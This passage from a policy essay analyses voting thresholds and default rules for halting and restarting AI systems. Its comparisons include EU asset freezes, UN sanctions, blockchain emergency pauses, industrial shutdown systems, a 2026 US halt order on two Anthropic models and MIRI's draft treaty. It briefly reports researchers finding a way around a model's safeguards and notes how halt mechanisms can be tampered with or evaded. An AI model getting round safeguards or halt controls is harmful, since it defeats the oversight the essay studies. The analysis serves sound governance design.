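- Russia has provided enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic or financial harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions in the war have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk of severe economic difficulties for the EU and its members.

The Commission must review the freeze by 31 December 2026 and every twelve months after that. It is unclear whether the freeze would end by itself once the conditions were met. Under one paragraph, the measures "shall cease to apply" at that point, but the next paragraph requires the Council to amend the regulation. According to Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, the freeze ends only if the Commission proposes an amendment and the Council passes it by qualified majority.

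On that reading, ending the freeze has become much harder. Until December 2025, any one of the 27 governments could have ended it by refusing to renew it. Now at least 15 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, would normally have to vote to end it, and even all 27 would have to wait for a proposal from the Commission. A peace treaty alone would not be enough, because of the condition on reparations. Supporters saw this difficulty as an advantage. American and Russian envoys had drafted a peace plan under which the EU would release the assets, with some going into investments with the United States and Russia. According to Fortune, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote after the vote that only the Europeans would decide what happens to the money.

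Two months before the change, Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) argued that expiry dates alone only preserve the veto, and that the EU should write conditions for removal or review instead. The regulation contains both. But a review creates much less pressure than an expiry date, because the freeze continues even if the Commission reports that the reasons for it have weakened and the Council ignores the report.

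### The legal objections

Hungary called the decision unlawful. According to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán sidelined*, the government argued that a sanction remains a foreign policy measure whatever the Council calls it, so it needs unanimity, and that the EU had not shown the genuine, immediate threat that would justify an exception. Hungary had an obvious interest in keeping its veto, but some independent lawyers reached a similar conclusion. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argued that the freeze still primarily serves foreign policy and exceeds the Council's powers under the treaty.

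Some governments that accepted the result still objected to the method. Belgium voted for the regulation, but Kreilinger cites a report that it joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Their worry was reasonable, because a small state that helps to remove Hungary's veto may later want to use its own on a different subject.

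The Russian central bank sued on 27 February 2026, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). O'Kane (2026), in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, reports the bank's claims that the regulation violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of sovereign assets, and that the treaty article on sanctions required a unanimous vote. The last argument matters most for voting rules, because if the court accepts it, relabelling a measure will not be enough to avoid a veto.

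The case was still open in October, when the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to join on the Council's side (РАПСИ, *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026). None of the four governments behind the statement on precedent is among the 12. The bank has also challenged a later regulation on a loan to Ukraine, under which the EU reserves a right to draw on the assets (Politis, *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*). Hungary lost a related case in September over the use of revenues from the assets. The judges dismissed it because they lacked jurisdiction over strategic choices in foreign policy, so the ruling does not settle the dispute over the freeze (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026).

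Kreilinger also warned that governments that had opposed the change might retaliate by vetoing other decisions. Hungary held up a loan to Ukraine and a new sanctions package in early 2026, but it had blocked similar measures before, so it is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation.

So far the freeze has done what its supporters wanted. When the sanctions on individuals nearly lapsed in September 2026, the central bank's €210 billion was not at risk. The EU could protect the freeze in this way only because all its members had already accepted a treaty with a second route to the same result. A halt body might also have a second route, perhaps unintentionally, if its founding agreement let a majority take "emergency" measures. The parties that wanted a pause could use that power to prolong it, and at another time a different majority could declare an economic emergency and restart the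 systems.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

A decision of the UN Security Council needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can use the veto to block a new action, but also to prevent the Council from ending one it has already begun. The lawyer David Caron called this second use the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

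The leading example was the near-total trade embargo that the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The embargo had no end date, and the Council kept it after Iraq had left Kuwait by the following spring. In April 1991 the Council decided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Permanent members could veto that agreement, so either the United States or Britain could keep the embargo going even if the other 14 members thought Iraq had complied.

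The embargo lasted almost 13 years, until the Council lifted it in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government. In 2004 the American-led team that searched for the weapons concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Nobody could be sure of this during the 1990s, partly because Iraq obstructed inspectors, so part of the delay was an honest response to uncertainty. But American officials also indicated that they wanted the sanctions to stay for as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, a condition the Council had not set. Setting a condition for ending a measure therefore gives little protection if one party can refuse to recognise that the condition has been met.

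Caron suggested that the Council could write a different voting rule into the resolution that imposes a measure, so that no single permanent member could block the measure's end. The Council more often used time limits. In May 2000 it limited an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to 12 months, then let it lapse after the two countries had made peace.

Time limits stop a single permanent member of the Security Council from prolonging a measure by veto, as could happen with the Iraq sanctions, but they also let one end a measure that nearly every other member wants to keep. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew sanctions on people accused of undermining peace in Mali. Russia vetoed the renewal, and the sanctions ended.

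### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The default posed a problem for the Western governments. If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then broke the deal, restoring them would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. If the Council only suspended the sanctions and had to renew the suspension regularly, any Western permanent member could end the relief by vetoing a renewal, so Iran would have little reason to sign.

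The Council's answer was a mechanism in Resolution 2231 that became known as the snapback. The resolution lifted the sanctions, but any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old sanctions came back. A permanent member that wanted them back could therefore make the complaint and veto the resolution that would have stopped them. The relief continued by default until someone complained, after which the default was for the sanctions to return. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

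The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members did not accept that the United States was still a participant, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other country applied them. A Council vote could not settle the matter because members disagreed over whether the 30 days had begun.

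Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they made their own complaint on 28 August 2025, citing a stock of enriched uranium far above the agreed limits. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The three governments were using the new default much as a holdout uses a veto, to seek concessions.

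They did not get satisfactory terms. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

If the sanctions had needed a vote to take effect, the four members that opposed them could have blocked them, since two were permanent members with a veto. Under the snapback, opponents needed nine votes to stop the sanctions, and they had only four. The voting rule worked as its drafters had planned.

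The EU restored its own sanctions within days, but Russia and China, two of the countries best placed to trade with Iran, refused to accept the result and treated the UN measures as having no legal force. They argued that the Europeans' complaint was void because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October, Russia and China joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired.

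Without the snapback, Russia and China would have vetoed the sanctions, and governments that wanted to restore them would have had no UN resolution to rely on. The outcome can still be read as a failure, since sanctions that Russia and China ignore put much less pressure on Iran.

### An AI pause with no end date

Suppose five parties pause a class of AI systems until all five agree to let them run again. A single party cannot end this pause by refusing to renew it, as it could if the pause expired every six months unless all five renewed it. But each party has a reverse veto, meaning it can keep the pause in place alone. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its own lasting reason to do so, such as the benefit to a rival company, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. The pause would then continue even if everyone knew the systems were safe.

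Written conditions for ending the pause would help only if the agreement also specified who decides whether they have been met. If the parties decide by unanimity, any one of them can block the end of the pause, as a permanent member of the Council could block the end of sanctions on Iraq. They could instead give the decision to named evaluators and let a finding of safety end the pause unless all five parties rejected it. This would protect developers from a pause that never ends, but it would require trusting the evaluators with a decision that governments may not want to give away.

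A snapback could make it easier to agree to restart a system. In the earlier example, a party that feared it could not halt a restarted system again refused the restart if it saw more than a 25 per cent chance that someone would block the new halt. If any party could reimpose the halt alone, nobody could block it, and the party could safely agree. The 30 days that Resolution 2231 allowed would be far too long for a system that can be copied in hours, so the halt would have to take effect first and the vote on lifting it would follow.

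A snapback works only if the party hosting the system obeys it. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that the host will call the complaint void and keep the system running. If the cautious party puts that risk above 25 per cent, it should refuse the restart, however well the snapback is drafted.

The EU has had the least trouble on this point because most of the money is in Belgium, and Euroclear obeys EU law. The EU does not need Russia's or Hungary's cooperation to keep the freeze in place. The effect of the sanctions on Iran depends on what Russian and Chinese companies do, and the effect of a ruling in Brazil's favour would depend on what the United States does about its own import duties. An AI pause could be in either position. If the chips that run a system are in a country that supports the pause, that country's government can keep them switched off whatever the other parties think.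 If they are in the holdout's own data centres, reversing the default gives the other four a legal claim against the holdout, but the system may keep running.

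## Setting different thresholds for stopping and restarting

A halt body can require different numbers of votes to stop a system and to restart it. For example, it could let any two of five parties order a halt and require four to end it. This makes stopping much easier than restarting. It also means the default no longer affects the outcome, as long as everyone votes.

### When the default drops out

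Call the number of parties n, the stop threshold k and the restart threshold r. If j parties want the system stopped and everyone votes, a halt passes when j is at least k. A restart passes when the other n − j parties number at least r, so j can be at most n − r. When j lies between these limits, neither motion passes and the system stays as it is. The number of splits in which this happens is

k + r − n − 1.

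If stopping and restarting both require unanimity among n parties, the default decides n − 1 of the n + 1 possible splits, or four out of six for five parties. If each requires three votes out of five, the default decides none. The same is true if stopping requires two votes and restarting requires four, because any two parties can halt the system, and if fewer than two want a halt, at least four are available to restart it.

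The same is true of any two thresholds that add up to n + 1. A cautious body can therefore choose a low stop threshold instead of a pause default, but it still needs a rule for abstentions. If one party wants a halt, three want the system running and one abstains, neither side has enough votes and the default matters again.

Raising the combined number of votes needed to stop and restart gives the default back some of its influence. With two votes to stop and five to restart, the system stays on or off, whichever it already was, when exactly one party wants a halt. A little of this influence may be useful, because without it one party that keeps changing its mind could switch the system on and off at every meeting.

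If the two thresholds add up to the number of parties or less, both motions can pass without any party changing its position. Suppose there are five parties, and stopping takes two votes while restarting takes three. Two parties could halt a system, the other three could restart it, and the first two could halt it again.

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit and began converting it to bitcoin through THORChain, a network of independently run computers, or nodes, that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. Some nodes voted to halt the trading, and others reversed the vote almost immediately. According to a developer quoted in The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?*, three votes could halt trading and four could undo the halt. THORChain later reported 93 active nodes. If each of them voted either to halt or to resume, both motions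 would have enough votes to pass in 87 of the 94 possible splits. The hackers finished converting the stolen ether in ten days, and 72 per cent of it went through THORChain, according to Bybit's chief executive.

### Two votes to stop, four to restart

In the error model used earlier, each of five parties overlooks a danger 20 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If two votes are enough for a halt, the body misses a danger only when at most one party notices it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.7 per cent. It stops a safe system when at least two parties raise false alarms, which happens about 2.3 per cent of the time.

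| Votes to stop | Votes to restart | Dangerous systems left running | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 0.00003% |

The first row matches unanimity with a pause default, and the last row matches unanimity with a run default. The choice between two votes and three matters only when exactly two parties see a danger. If 2 per cent of all systems are dangerous, a system that alarms exactly two parties has a slightly less than 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Two votes are therefore a better threshold than three if a missed halt is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless one. Letting a single party stop a system is better than either only if a missed halt is more than about 1,560 times as bad.

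The advantage of the two-vote threshold changes if the parties share evidence or if one of them votes the same way whatever the evidence.

| | Two to stop, four to restart: missed halts | Two to stop, four to restart: needless halts | Three each way: missed halts | Three each way: needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.7% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| Parties share all their evidence in half of cases | 10% | 3.6% | 13% | 2.6% |
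| One party always votes to stop | 0.2% | 19% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| One party always votes to run | 2.7% | 1.4% | 18% | 0.05% |

Most of the benefit disappears if the parties rely on the same evidence, because no threshold helps when they all overlook the same danger. If one party always votes to stop, perhaps to hold back a competitor, a false alarm from any of the other four is enough to cause a halt. The two-vote rule is still better than requiring unanimity for a restart, which would let this party stop every system by itself. But two such parties could stop everything under the two-vote rule. Where governments act in blocs, the body could require the two votes to come from different blocs.

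Frequent restart votes also weaken the rule. If the parties judge a halted dangerous system afresh each month, it has a 0.7 per cent chance of being restarted at each vote and about an 8 per cent chance of being restarted within a year. The body could refuse to hold another restart vote unless somebody presents new evidence.

### Shutdown systems in industry

Chemical plants and refineries face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must detect danger to trigger an automatic shutdown. Engineers write the threshold as "one out of two" or "two out of three". If each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of dangerous conditions and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, one out of two cuts missed shutdowns to 0.01 per cent but nearly doubles false ones. Two out of two does the opposite. Two out of three reduces both to about 0.03 per cent, which helps to explain why it is so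 common.

Under IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, a plant that has shut down normally stays in its safe state until somebody resets it, even if its readings have returned to normal. Engineers also often use power to hold a valve in its running position, so that a power cut moves it to the safe position.

The sensors can also fail together, for instance if the same dirt blocks all of them. If 5 per cent of the missed readings in the example affected all three sensors at once, these shared failures would cause more missed shutdowns than the independent ones. Plants guard against this by using sensors of different types or from different makers, and a halt body would want separate tests for the same reason.

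The threshold for stopping a system may not matter if someone can tamper with the mechanism that applies it. In 2017 attackers put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which could have let them disable the shutdown system whatever the sensors read. The plant shut down because engineers had designed the controllers to stop it if a check found a mismatch between a controller's redundant processors, and one did. In a group that votes on halting an AI system, the comparable weak point is whoever counts the votes and carries out the order.

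### Emergency pauses in blockchain protocols

Unlike sensors, the members of a halt body have a stake in the result. Committees that can pause blockchain protocols are a closer comparison in this respect. These protocols are programs that hold and move money under published rules. Thieves who find a flaw can take the money in minutes, but the people who govern a protocol may need days or weeks to vote on a response. Many protocols therefore let a small committee pause them before the vote.

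| Pause | Who can start it | How long it lasts | How it can end early or continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKsync, soft freeze | 3 of 8 | 12 hours | 6 of 8 can end it |
| ZKsync, hard freeze | 6 of 8 | 7 days | 6 of 8 can end it |
| Lido, older system | 3 of 6 | 11 days, once | 5 of 6 can extend it indefinitely in some circumstances |
| Lido, newer system | A committee | 21 days, once for each part of the protocol | A vote of token holders decides what follows |
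| THORChain | 1 node | About 1.5 hours | Each further node can add or remove the same amount |

ZKsync is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. ZK Nation's *Schedule 3* requires three votes from the network's Security Council for a soft freeze and six to unfreeze. These add up to one more than the council's eight members, so the formula gives zero. Until a vote in April 2026, the council had 12 members and needed three votes to freeze and nine to unfreeze, so one split of the votes could have produced both results. The ZKsync Security Council (2026) kept the freeze threshold at three so that a minimum number of members would take part, but the change also removed the overlap.

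In a drill described in *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run*, the council collected five signatures within 25 minutes. Any drill makes the response look somewhat better than it would be in a real emergency, but a halt body that never practised would not know whether it could reach its stop threshold in time.

Lido pools its customers' ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Under the older rules in Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, three of six committee members could pause withdrawals once. Making that pause indefinite required five of the six votes and was possible only during a serious dispute between Lido's customers and its token holders. Lido's *LIP-28* justifies the higher threshold on the grounds that an indefinite pause lasts longer and isn't urgent. Lido lets any single committee member halt new deposits, where one risk is that a large majority of the committee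 colludes.

The committee's pause power expired after at most a year, so token holders had to keep renewing it. According to *CircuitBreaker*, Lido's 2026 proposal to replace it, nobody triggered a pause in three years. One supporter of the proposal pointed out that the protocol was effectively unprotected whenever the old power had expired and the new one had not begun. Under the proposal, a committee keeps its power by periodically signaling that it is still active. If it fails to signal, it loses the power until token holders restore it.

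The attack on Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows the danger of letting an emergency power expire. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error and took more than $100 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Emergency controls froze Balancer's newer pools of money about 20 minutes after the first alert. But its power to pause many older pools had expired, as Rekt's *Balancer* recounts, and the attackers kept emptying them. The power to pause had an end date, as did the pause itself. The drafters of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by letting its emergency powers lapse while old models are still in use.

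There is less evidence about deliberate misuse. THORChain's founder and node operators froze withdrawals in January 2025, a month before the Bybit theft, when the network could not cover about $200 million that it owed. The freeze locked in almost $100 million of savers' money. One investor compared it to a bankruptcy freeze that prevents a rush to withdraw, which is a legitimate reason for a pause. A less charitable reading is that the operators stopped withdrawals when the network's own money was at stake, but let trading continue when the Bybit hackers were paying it fees, which came to $5.5 million.

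### A halt by one department

The US halt order against Anthropic in June 2026 came from a single department. The company had released the two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

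An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived that evening, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models, in the United States or abroad. The letter's stated reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy them.

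The order did not mention American users, but by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The two sides disagree about whether the company could have avoided this. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* accused the company of not taking the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details and that the company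 had never refused to fix anything. Only people with a stake in the dispute have described these calls, so it is hard to judge who is right.

The evidence on the bypass itself is better. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the test. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

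Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, but access was limited to a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

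By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions the company had accepted: to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

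No court decided whether the order was lawful. Lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted that giving someone remote access to a model counts as an export, because the department's earlier advisory opinions on cloud software suggested that it does not (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). An Anthropic customer sued but dropped the case once access returned. In August, five U.S. senators asked the administration what criteria it used to impose and lift such restrictions, and how a company could respond or appeal. They warned that customers who could not predict the next halt might turn to Chinese models.

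### What a second consent would have changed

Several parts of the government discussed the order, but Lutnick alone issued it. With the error rates used above, a single authority misses 20 per cent of needed halts and stops 5 per cent of safe systems. If two independent authorities must agree to a halt, they stop only 0.25 per cent of safe systems but miss 36 per cent of needed halts. If either can halt a system and both must agree to restart it, they miss only 4 per cent of needed halts but stop nearly 10 per cent of safe systems.

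On 12 June the outcome would have depended largely on who the second authority was. The Treasury had passed on Amazon's warning and would probably have agreed to the halt. An independent evaluator could have checked whether other public models could do the same things, and might have refused the halt or asked for a narrower one. It might also have noticed that an order aimed at foreigners would switch the models off for Americans too. But if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, users could have exploited it during the evaluation.

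The second consent could instead have come a few days after the halt. If the order had needed that consent within 72 hours to stay in force, the deadline would have been the evening of Monday 15 June. Anthropic's technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday, so the second authority could have heard from both sides. If it had refused to confirm the order, Fable would have come back about two weeks earlier than it did.

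Requiring a second consent for the partial release on 26 June might have hurt the company. The National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls even before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. If the agency's consent had been required, the models might have stayed off longer. But customers who did get access would have been safer from another sudden change, because Lutnick could not have revised the list alone.

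The final stage raises the bargaining problem again. Cooperation on future models goes beyond fixing one bypass, and a company whose best products are off the market can't easily refuse. A second authority could have limited the conditions to the danger that prompted the halt, but it could also have added its own. A rule about which conditions are allowed would therefore probably be more useful than requiring a second approval.

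### Limits on short halts

A time limit is the simplest protection against a party that halts systems too readily. Lido's 21-day limit allows for two five-day votes, the minimum four-day wait its rules require before a decision takes effect, and a spare week. By the same reasoning, a body that can halt AI systems would get a few days if all its members could meet quickly. If they could not, it would perhaps get closer to 30 days, as with the emergency power in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

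Parties can get around a time limit on halts by starting a new halt when the last one expires. Five parties that could each halt a system for a week could keep it off for five weeks by taking turns. On Balancer, pauses of some newer pools expire after six months, but *Payload PR* notes that an authorised user can end a pause and begin another in the same transaction, which restarts the six months. The limit should therefore apply to the total time a system spends halted, whoever orders the halt. Even a single short halt can do a lot of damage if a rival times it for a product launch.

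Repeat limits deal with serial halts but can leave no way to halt in a later emergency. A Lido committee can pause each part of the protocol only once before it needs a new vote of token holders. If someone provokes it into a false alarm, it has no pause left for a real attack. ZKsync allows one soft and one hard freeze, after which it must pass an emergency repair before it can freeze again. The repair needs six council votes and the approval of two other groups, so if they cannot agree, the protocol may reopen with its flaw and no freeze available. A body that halts AI systems would also have to decide again whether a slightly altered model counts as a new system, because a new system would get a fresh allowance of halts.

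A third approach is to require more votes the longer a halt lasts. One party might be able to stop a system for three days, two for up to 30 days, and three for longer. If the parties' judgments stay the same, 23 per cent of safe systems would be off for at least three days, but only 2.3 per cent would be off for longer than that, and 0.12 per cent for more than 30 days. Nearly every dangerous system would stop at first, but 5.8 per cent would be running after 30 days because fewer than three parties had noticed the danger. If two votes were enough to continue a halt indefinitely, that figure would be 0.7 per cent.

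Rising thresholds also give a developer that expects the halt to lapse a reason to withhold test results until it does, so the body could pause the countdown while a request for evidence remains unanswered. The party that ordered the halt might be tempted to offer something in exchange for the extra vote. In a group of five it could ask any of four others, so none of them could demand much, though they could demand more as the threshold rose.

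The party that orders a halt may also keep its reasons secret. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, so a second party could not have made an informed decision from the letter alone. If any one party can stop a system, the body could require the party that does so to share its evidence with the others, in confidence if necessary, before the first time limit runs out.

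## Checking every decision point in a draft agreement

An agreement to halt AI systems involves many decisions, and each can have its own default. A treaty might forbid a training run until every party approves it, which is a pause default, but let any one party cancel an order to stop that run, which is a run default. Someone who checked only the main voting rule could miss the second default.

Three steps will catch most gaps of this kind.

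1. List every decision point, meaning any step at which somebody can start, keep, end or disable a halt. Appointments, budgets and inspections belong on the list, because a halt may depend on them.
2. For each decision point, work out what holds if the parties never agree.
3. Work out who can cause that result alone.

Few proposals for halting AI are detailed enough to check this way. One that is detailed enough is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025.

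### A council of two

The draft would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until the work is safe, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement and may add members. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), led by a Director-General, tracks AI chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits.

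The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. Runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal without an exemption. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a leading model in August 2025, took to train.

| Decision point | What holds if the two countries disagree | Who can cause that alone |
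|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between the two limits | The run does not start | An inspector from either country |
| Pausing a run in progress | The run probably continues | Either council member |
| Resuming a paused run | Unclear | Depends on when a veto is allowed |
| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | The old limit returns | Either council member |
| Exempting a project from the limits | The limits apply | Either council member |
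| Inspecting a suspected secret site | No inspection | Either council member, including the suspect |
| Appointing the Director-General | The post stays empty | Either council member |
| Adopting a budget | Unclear | Either council member |
| Amending the agreement | The text stays as it is | Either council member |
| Lifting the whole halt | The halt continues | Either council member |

Article III requires "consensus among members" for anything the council does on its own initiative. The council has only two members, so every disagreement leads to the default. The defaults are cautious at the beginning and end of the process, where disagreement keeps systems off by making it hard to start a run or lift the halt. They are much less cautious in the middle, where disagreement cancels emergency limits, prevents inspections and probably keeps an alarming run going.

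The rule for starting a run is the clearest. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the training facility, and both must approve the run in writing. Either inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications", and the draft sets no deadline. The rule applies to every country in the agreement, so a Japanese laboratory would also need both signatures. In the error model used earlier, two independent inspectors would let 4 per cent of dangerous runs start and refuse about 10 per cent of safe ones. An inspector could also refuse a safe run to hold back a competitor, though the other country could then refuse runs in retaliation.

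### Whether one country can veto a pause

Article IV lets the CTB pause a training run that is under way if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour, "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed". Article III gives each council member "veto power over decisions by the CTB". Together, these clauses appear to let either country veto both the pause and the later decision to resume.

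A lawyer could dispute this broad reading of the veto, but it seems more likely than the narrow one. The wording of Article III is general, and the notes on it explain that the technical body's quick decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". MIRI's *Summary* likewise describes the veto over the body's decisions without mentioning exceptions. The case for a narrower reading is that the draft repeats in several places that a particular power is subject to the council's veto, such as the power to exempt medical technology from the limits. The clause on pause orders has no such reminder, so perhaps the veto was not meant to reach them. Judging a run safe might also count as a technical finding rather than a decision.

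The draft sets no deadline for a veto, which creates a problem of timing. Suppose the CTB pauses a run in China and China accepts this at first. A month later the CTB finds the run safe, but the United States vetoes that finding. China could then veto the original pause order, leaving no order in force, and resume the run. Without a deadline, the country that wants the run can always get its way. If a veto had to come within three days, the advantage would pass to the United States after the third day, because China could no longer cancel the order and the United States could block the restart indefinitely. One added sentence could fix the rule, but the two countries might find it hard to agree on the wording.

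Scher and colleagues want a technical body that can act fast, but they include the veto because they expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. A more limited power to overrule the body might meet the same need. Under reverse consensus, for instance, a pause order would stand unless both countries agreed to cancel it. The error model gives a rough comparison if the CTB is as fallible as the two countries and all three err independently.

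| Who can cancel a pause order | Dangerous runs that continue | Safe runs that stay paused |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 5% |
| The two countries together | 23% | 0.5% |
| Either country alone | 49% | 0.01% |

Letting the two countries cancel an order together would remove nine-tenths of the needless pauses and miss only slightly more dangers. Letting either country cancel alone would more than double the missed dangers. The gap is wider if the country hosting a run always protects it. Every dangerous run in that country would continue under the rule in the last row, compared with 36 per cent if both countries had to agree to cancel.

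The draft would allow training runs above 10²⁴ operations only with an exemption, and MIRI expects models below that size to be harmless if they are trained with 2025 methods. A missed pause would therefore usually matter less than for a much larger model. But the CTB would order a pause only after seeing something that worried it, and that would be some evidence that MIRI's expectation was wrong.

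### Limits that lapse or weaken

The Director-General can change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either country can restore the old limit by refusing approval, just as one EU member can end sanctions that need unanimous renewal. The draft does not specify whether the general veto applies during the 30 days, or whether the Director-General can issue the same change again on day 31. If the veto applies, an emergency limit might last only a few hours.

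Permanent amendments need the consent of both council members. Other countries may suggest amendments but cannot vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend this rule because it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. They also worry that overzealous officials, if unchecked, might impose misguided restrictions. Both points are sensible, but resistance to change is a drawback when the limits need tightening, since either member can block that too.

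The limits would probably need tightening fairly often. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued through a four-year deadlock in the council, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that needed about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects progress to continue under a computing limit for this reason. To prevent this, MIRI's draft also restricts research, but MIRI accepts in the notes that some progress may be impossible to stop.

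A limit that stays the same on paper may allow much more dangerous systems a few years later, so the check should cover what the limit would allow then, as well as today, if nobody agrees to change it. The agreement could instead lower the limit by a fixed amount every year unless both countries voted to keep it, although this would be too strict if the research restrictions worked well.

### Inspections that the suspect can refuse

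A country that suspects another of hiding a data centre can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Under the draft, the inspection needs "approval by consensus of the Executive Council". China and the United States could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory, and an inspection in any other country would need both of them to agree.

MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council's members vote against them within 12 hours. Disputes have the same problem, because the draft's council must reach consensus before it can find that a country has broken the agreement, and the accused country may be one of the council's two members. Losing governments had a similar veto over trade rulings before 1995.

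Besides relying on inspections, each of the two countries would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the CTB learned. If either had credible evidence of a secret attempt to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow it to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. The draft treats these as a last resort, but they need no vote. Inspections do, so a worried country that could not get an inspection approved could still bomb the data centre on its own authority. A default that favoured inspections would give it a less dangerous option.

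### How the halt would end

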